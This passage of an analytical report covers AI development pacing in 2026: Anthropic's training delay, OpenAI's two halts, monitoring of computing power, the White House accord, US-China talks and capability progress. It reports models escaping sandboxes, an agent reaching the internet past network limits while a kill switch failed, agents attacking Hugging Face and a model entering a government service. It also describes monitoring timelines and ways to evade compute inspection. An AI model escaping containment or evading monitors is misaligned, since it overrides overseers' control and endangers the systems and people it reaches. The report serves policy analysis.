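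He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed and Anthropic's progress was delayed by the full six weeks, Anthropic would lose 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

The delay will probably slow capabilities by much less than six weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that it covers pretraining and not all of the company's research and development, which is why Lifland and colleagues expected a similar delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. However, Parekh reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more were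 moving, including several senior leaders. If they stay there, this could slow capabilities for much longer than six weeks.

Two of the other steps apply after training. Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better tools for detecting misuse, and it delayed the full internal use of one model. A halt to public releases protects people from misuse but doesn't slow recursive self-improvement, since the company's own researchers can keep using the models. It could even speed up development if the company shifted computing power from serving customers to research.

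Outsiders can't easily tell whether a postponed training run is a sacrifice. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. That is plausible, but embedded evaluators could give a better answer by checking whether Anthropic had really planned to start in November and what it did with the computing power it had reserved. If it used that computing power to train existing models further, it gave up less than the announcement suggests.

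Amodei's fifth principle would turn this kind of decision into a rule. The government would block the training or deployment of a model above a capability threshold until safety and security caught up. This most closely matches the argument that the danger lies in the gap between capability and safety, and it would slow careless companies more than careful ones. It also requires measures of both capability and safety, and there is no measure of either that all companies accept.

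Parekh reports that Amodei credits OpenAI with proposing perplexity as a measure of capability. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower scores are better. An auditor can measure it easily if everyone uses the same text and the same units. But later training can make a model much better at hacking or working as an agent without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so perplexity alone could miss the abilities that matter most. Alignment has no equivalent score. After the July letter, one person quoted by Mowshowitz supported the idea of a speed limit but did not know how anyone would measure the speed.

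Based on the figures above, a 14-day wait and one postponed training run probably slow capability progress by a few per cent at most, which gives some support to Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". These steps are more useful as trials, because Anthropic can find out what it loses by waiting and how to separate safety work from other research. That would help lawmakers design a longer waiting period. However, if alignment turns out to need years of extra work, even successful trials will not provide it.

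### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI stopped parts of its development twice in 2026, each time after a model had escaped a restricted environment. It announced the first halt on 18 August, having paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and that the company was still dealing with the attack on Hugging Face.

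Some work stayed on hold longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many jobs could restart only after staff had moved them to more secure environments, and that safety and alignment work had priority. OpenAI also began monitoring much more of its models' tool use. Under the new rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, and must pause the training run or test if they can't (Fortune, 2026).

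The second halt followed an escape on 20 September, when a research agent found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. This was well within the August limits, but the model had already reached the internet. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company's "kill switch failed".

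This halt lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's own account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models and barred them from using tools, but kept ChatGPT and its developer services running. It abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more alignment work, even though its rewards already penalised this kind of escape. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

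OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration. It doubted that safety cases for AI could easily become as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

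In November, OpenAI divided its safeguards into three stages: research, use by staff and use by the public. A model must now pass a review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that models are trained without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

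The 35 seconds start when the order is given, not when the escape begins. In September, reviewers learned of the problem up to 18 minutes after it began, so a faster switch alone would have saved little time. The automatic stop could save much more if the monitoring detects the escape. Of these measures, only cutting the internet connection is meant to prevent an escape.

OpenAI regarded the September halt as pacing and announced it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It fits Altman's broad definition, which counts any slowdown caused by safety work. Neither halt meets the stricter definition, a limit on how fast capabilities improve. Both were short pauses to repair something that had failed, OpenAI alone decided when to resume, and no rule prevented it from making up the lost time. Even if all its research had stopped, the halts would have taken up only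 about 25 of the 92 days from August to October. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted after the first halt that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

The rules that followed are closer to pacing, because they apply even when nothing has gone wrong. If OpenAI has to delay a run until the safety documentation is good enough, its capabilities will improve only as fast as its safety work allows. This is much like Amodei's fifth principle, except that OpenAI decides what is good enough. Rivals could treat the rule as a real limit only if evaluators had seen the documentation and knew of runs that OpenAI had delayed under the rule.

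### Monitoring computing power across borders

Embedded evaluators are less promising for checking a foreign rival, because China is unlikely to let American evaluators work inside its AI companies, and the United States is unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into its own. In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if several leading developers "in multiple countries" agreed to "stop under the same conditions", Fortune (2026) reported. According to Scientific American, it cited arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and said developers would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Such proof would also address the doubts of domestic sceptics like the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who told the magazine that he didn't think the call was genuine.

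The best-known precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. For 13 years, inspectors from each country kept watch outside a missile factory in the other. They could do this because missiles are large and leave factories through a gate. AI models are harder to monitor this way because a model is a file that fits on a few disks, and anyone who has it can copy it.

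The computers that train frontier models are much harder to hide. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 specialised chips, each of which needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. Together they draw 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. Satellite images can show buildings, power lines and cooling equipment on that scale. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could also register each chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says it is.

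Inspectors could use this information to enforce a limit on the size of training runs. They could count the chips in a data centre, compare the total with sales records and examine logs of how long large groups of chips ran the same job. Special hardware might confirm a job's size without revealing the model or data, which would matter to companies and governments afraid of espionage. Both sides would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

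A country could cheat by using smuggled chips or renting computers abroad, as some Chinese developers already do. It could also divide a training run between ten sites of 15 megawatts each, which would look much more like ordinary data centres. Splitting a run this way makes training slower and harder to organise, which would limit cheating but not prevent it. An agreement wouldn't have to catch every small violation, because a hidden run matters most when it is large enough to overtake everyone else.

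Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. If they halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, after three years a developer can obey an unchanged limit and train a model that would once have needed eight times the limit. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring a larger number of ordinary data centres under inspection.

Monitoring computing power is also poorly suited to the speed limit that Amodei wants to agree with China. A chip running a model that designs its successor draws about as much power as one running the same model for customers. Inspectors could tell that a large training run had started, but they couldn't tell from electricity use whether the previous model had helped to prepare it. To check a 60-day waiting period, they would need to see what the model was doing, which would require much of the access that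 makes embedded evaluators hard to accept.

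## What governments and companies did after the call

In his September essay, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators, support limits on the pace of progress and seek agreements with China. Over the next 12 weeks, the US government persuaded six companies to promise outside audits, and the US and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither step limits how fast AI improves, and President Trump continued to resist new rules.

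### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration had little sympathy for the warnings. A senior Pentagon official had dismissed Coxon's claims before the essay appeared, and Trump responded to the essay by saying that America had to win. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, so it can't be credited to Amodei's call alone.

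Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who still ran Nvidia at the time. The text takes up one page and the signatures another. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

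1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

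The accord covers training as well as finished models, an advance on laws that focus on released products. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. But an auditor who visited once a year could satisfy the third layer, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators with access like an employee's. None of the four layers limits the pace of progress, so Zuckerberg could sign without changing his mind about a coordinated slowdown. Musk's signature committed him to more than his three-word endorsement of the essay had.

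The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment but not a fine. Embarrassment may not be enough to deter a company if, as in the prisoner's dilemma, it would gain more by racing while the others slow down than by slowing down with them.

The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* goes further and describes the White House as weighing binding regulation. That seems too strong, since Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the same occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David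 Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and asked Congress to put the new term into law. The official term now covers even ordinary chatbots. Researchers use "superintelligence" for something far more capable, so readers of government documents will have to check which meaning applies.

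### Agreements with China

China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Economic officials from the two countries had already met in New York to discuss early warnings of AI threats, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports. Trump and Xi then agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

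ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are almost identical but use different names for the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese statement still uses "AI".

Wu (2026) writes in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought working groups could keep future problems from escalating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S.-China channel would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the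 channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

An incident in Australia shows how that could happen. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of a government service for Medicare statistics. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If a model entered a Chinese ministry's systems in the same way, officials in Beijing would have to work out whether they were dealing with a runaway program or American spies, and a prompt message from Washington might help.

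A government can send that message only if it knows what happened, and OpenAI itself was slow to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A channel between governments would also need rules that make companies report incidents quickly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major operation should start without a person being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed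 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Amodei had proposed several levels of agreement with China. The military promise resembles the easiest, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses. Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release, which would be the next level, but China's public summary did not mention them. Neither government announced anything resembling a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

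Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the piece, thought the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting more modestly, with the two countries exchanging non-sensitive technical information.

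US policy came closer to Amodei's advice on chips. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The administration had its own reasons for these restrictions, so they don't show that Amodei persuaded it. He had presented chip controls as a way to gain time for safety, but without a slowdown they mainly help American companies stay ahead.

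China also promoted AI safety at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, which it chaired in 2026. A senior Chinese official said members had reached a consensus after in-depth talks on AI (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). The talks were about safe deployment and responsible use, which are compatible with developing AI at full speed.

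The European Union and Britain depended less on new promises. The EU's AI Act had already placed legal duties on developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was already testing frontier models.

### Congress and public opinion

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that went much further than pacing, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

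Amodei's plan would let a company eventually build a superintelligence if it moved slowly enough and its safety work kept up, while the bill would prohibit building one unless Congress changed the law. The two approaches would look similar only during the pause, when developers would have to stop instead of slowing down.

The list of precursor traits may matter more than the ban itself, because a ban that took effect only once superintelligence existed would come too late. A broad list could cover models that millions of people already use, which is the objection in Reason's headline, while a narrow one could let a company come very close to superintelligence without breaking the law. Amodei's capability thresholds raise the same problem, but a mistake there would be less serious, since a company that crossed a threshold could continue after improving its safety work.

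The bill had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress. This is closer to the position of Amodei, who also wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but by making companies wait between generations of models. Sanders still demanded a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, which Newsweek covered in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

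The companies' own proposals were less developed as legislation. Amodei published an early outline. Huamani says OpenAI's ideal federal framework would include common tests, independent assessments, clear rules for reporting incidents and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. A limit on the pace of AI development would be unenforceable without these measures, though they would not slow development themselves.

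Politicians who want to slow AI can cite the October poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The question didn't include any policy, so those respondents may want anything from better safety tests to a permanent ban. They may also have been thinking of jobs, electricity bills or fake videos rather than extinction.

A poll taken after the call can't show whether the call changed anyone's mind unless pollsters had asked the same question before September. Coxon's post eventually passed 150 million views, according to Constantin, but people can view a post without agreeing with it, and one person can view it several times.

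### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The insurance news site Claims Journal, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

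The warnings help the plaintiffs in one respect, since a company can't easily call a danger imaginary after its chief executive has described it in public. But a warning that AI could kill everyone doesn't establish how likely that is, or that a particular company is acting unfairly. California law also generally requires private plaintiffs to show that they have already lost money or property because of the challenged practice, which is hard to do in a case about a future catastrophe.

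The four consumers who sued in September accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down, while the nonprofits accuse the companies of unlawfully continuing development. Both groups use the executives' public statements as evidence. Even if both cases fail, company lawyers may advise executives and staff to say less about the risks, which would give the public less of the insider testimony that started the debate.

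### Companies that stayed apart

Meta was the clearest dissenter among the large American developers. Zuckerberg's view is that each company can ensure safety on its own, which is harder to accept after Meta disclosed in August that its models had reached beyond their test environment. According to Open Magazine, he supported several layers of auditing at the White House and said the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended.

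Nvidia signed the accord too, although Huang had dismissed predictions of extinction. "Safety is how trust is earned," he said at the signing. Microsoft's chief executive had welcomed deliberate pacing with conditions, but Microsoft did not sign. All six signatories were American, so the accord did not bind any Chinese developer.

Endorsing Amodei's essay didn't end the competition either. On 10 November, Musk said that SpaceXAI's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months (*Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, International Business Times, 2026). A company that was pacing itself would find it hard to catch up within a few months with a rival moving at nearly full speed.

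### Whether development slowed

The public record from the 12 weeks after the essay shows no obvious slowdown:

- **6 October:** OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the result in *The Mathocalypse*.
- **16 October:** An internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some logic problems are. Anthropic (2026) published it in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October.
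- **9 November:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public, and offered Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, as 74.2%. When the test appeared in January 2025, the best models scored below 10%.
- **November:** OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments.
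- **1 December:** Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.
- **4 December:** An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Those scores are still far above the less than 1% that frontier models scored when the test appeared in March.

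The British result is directly relevant to Amodei's fear of an AI-run botnet. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168, and that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. However, nobody was defending the network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access. Taking over the internet would mean defeating many different systems while people tried to stop the attack. The test shows rapid progress towards the capability Amodei described, but not that any model has reached it.

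Releases are nonetheless a poor guide to how fast a company is progressing, mainly because they come late. If a model takes five months from the start of training to release, one released in November began training in June, well before the call. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining until January could not have affected Fable 5.2 and will not affect its releases until 2027.

A company can also keep releasing products while its research is stopped. OpenAI presented a range of new products, including a personal assistant, at its developer conference on 29 September. Its second halt was still in force that day, so it was not training its newest models. Conversely, a company could stop releasing models and still make rapid progress internally. Internal models produced the results of 16 October and 4 December.

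Small slowdowns are also hard to detect over a short period. If a company had cut its pace by 10% on 12 September, it would have been only about eight days behind its original schedule by 5 December. Ordinary delays in testing or marketing could easily hide that.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. It would include the following, recorded in the same way before and after the call:

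- when each large training run started and how much computing power it used
- when researchers began using each new model to develop the next one
- how every internal model scored on the same secret tests
- how much staff time and computing power went to capabilities and how much to safety.

Embedded evaluators could collect these figures and publish them after a few months, when they would be less useful to competitors. The closest thing so far is METR's estimate that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

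That is stronger evidence than any list of releases, and it suggests that Anthropic, which had called for a slowdown, was progressing faster than in 2025. It doesn't show whether Anthropic sped up or slowed down between August and October, because METR compared October with the previous year. It also doesn't rule out pacing in Altman's looser sense, since Anthropic might have improved even faster without its safety work.
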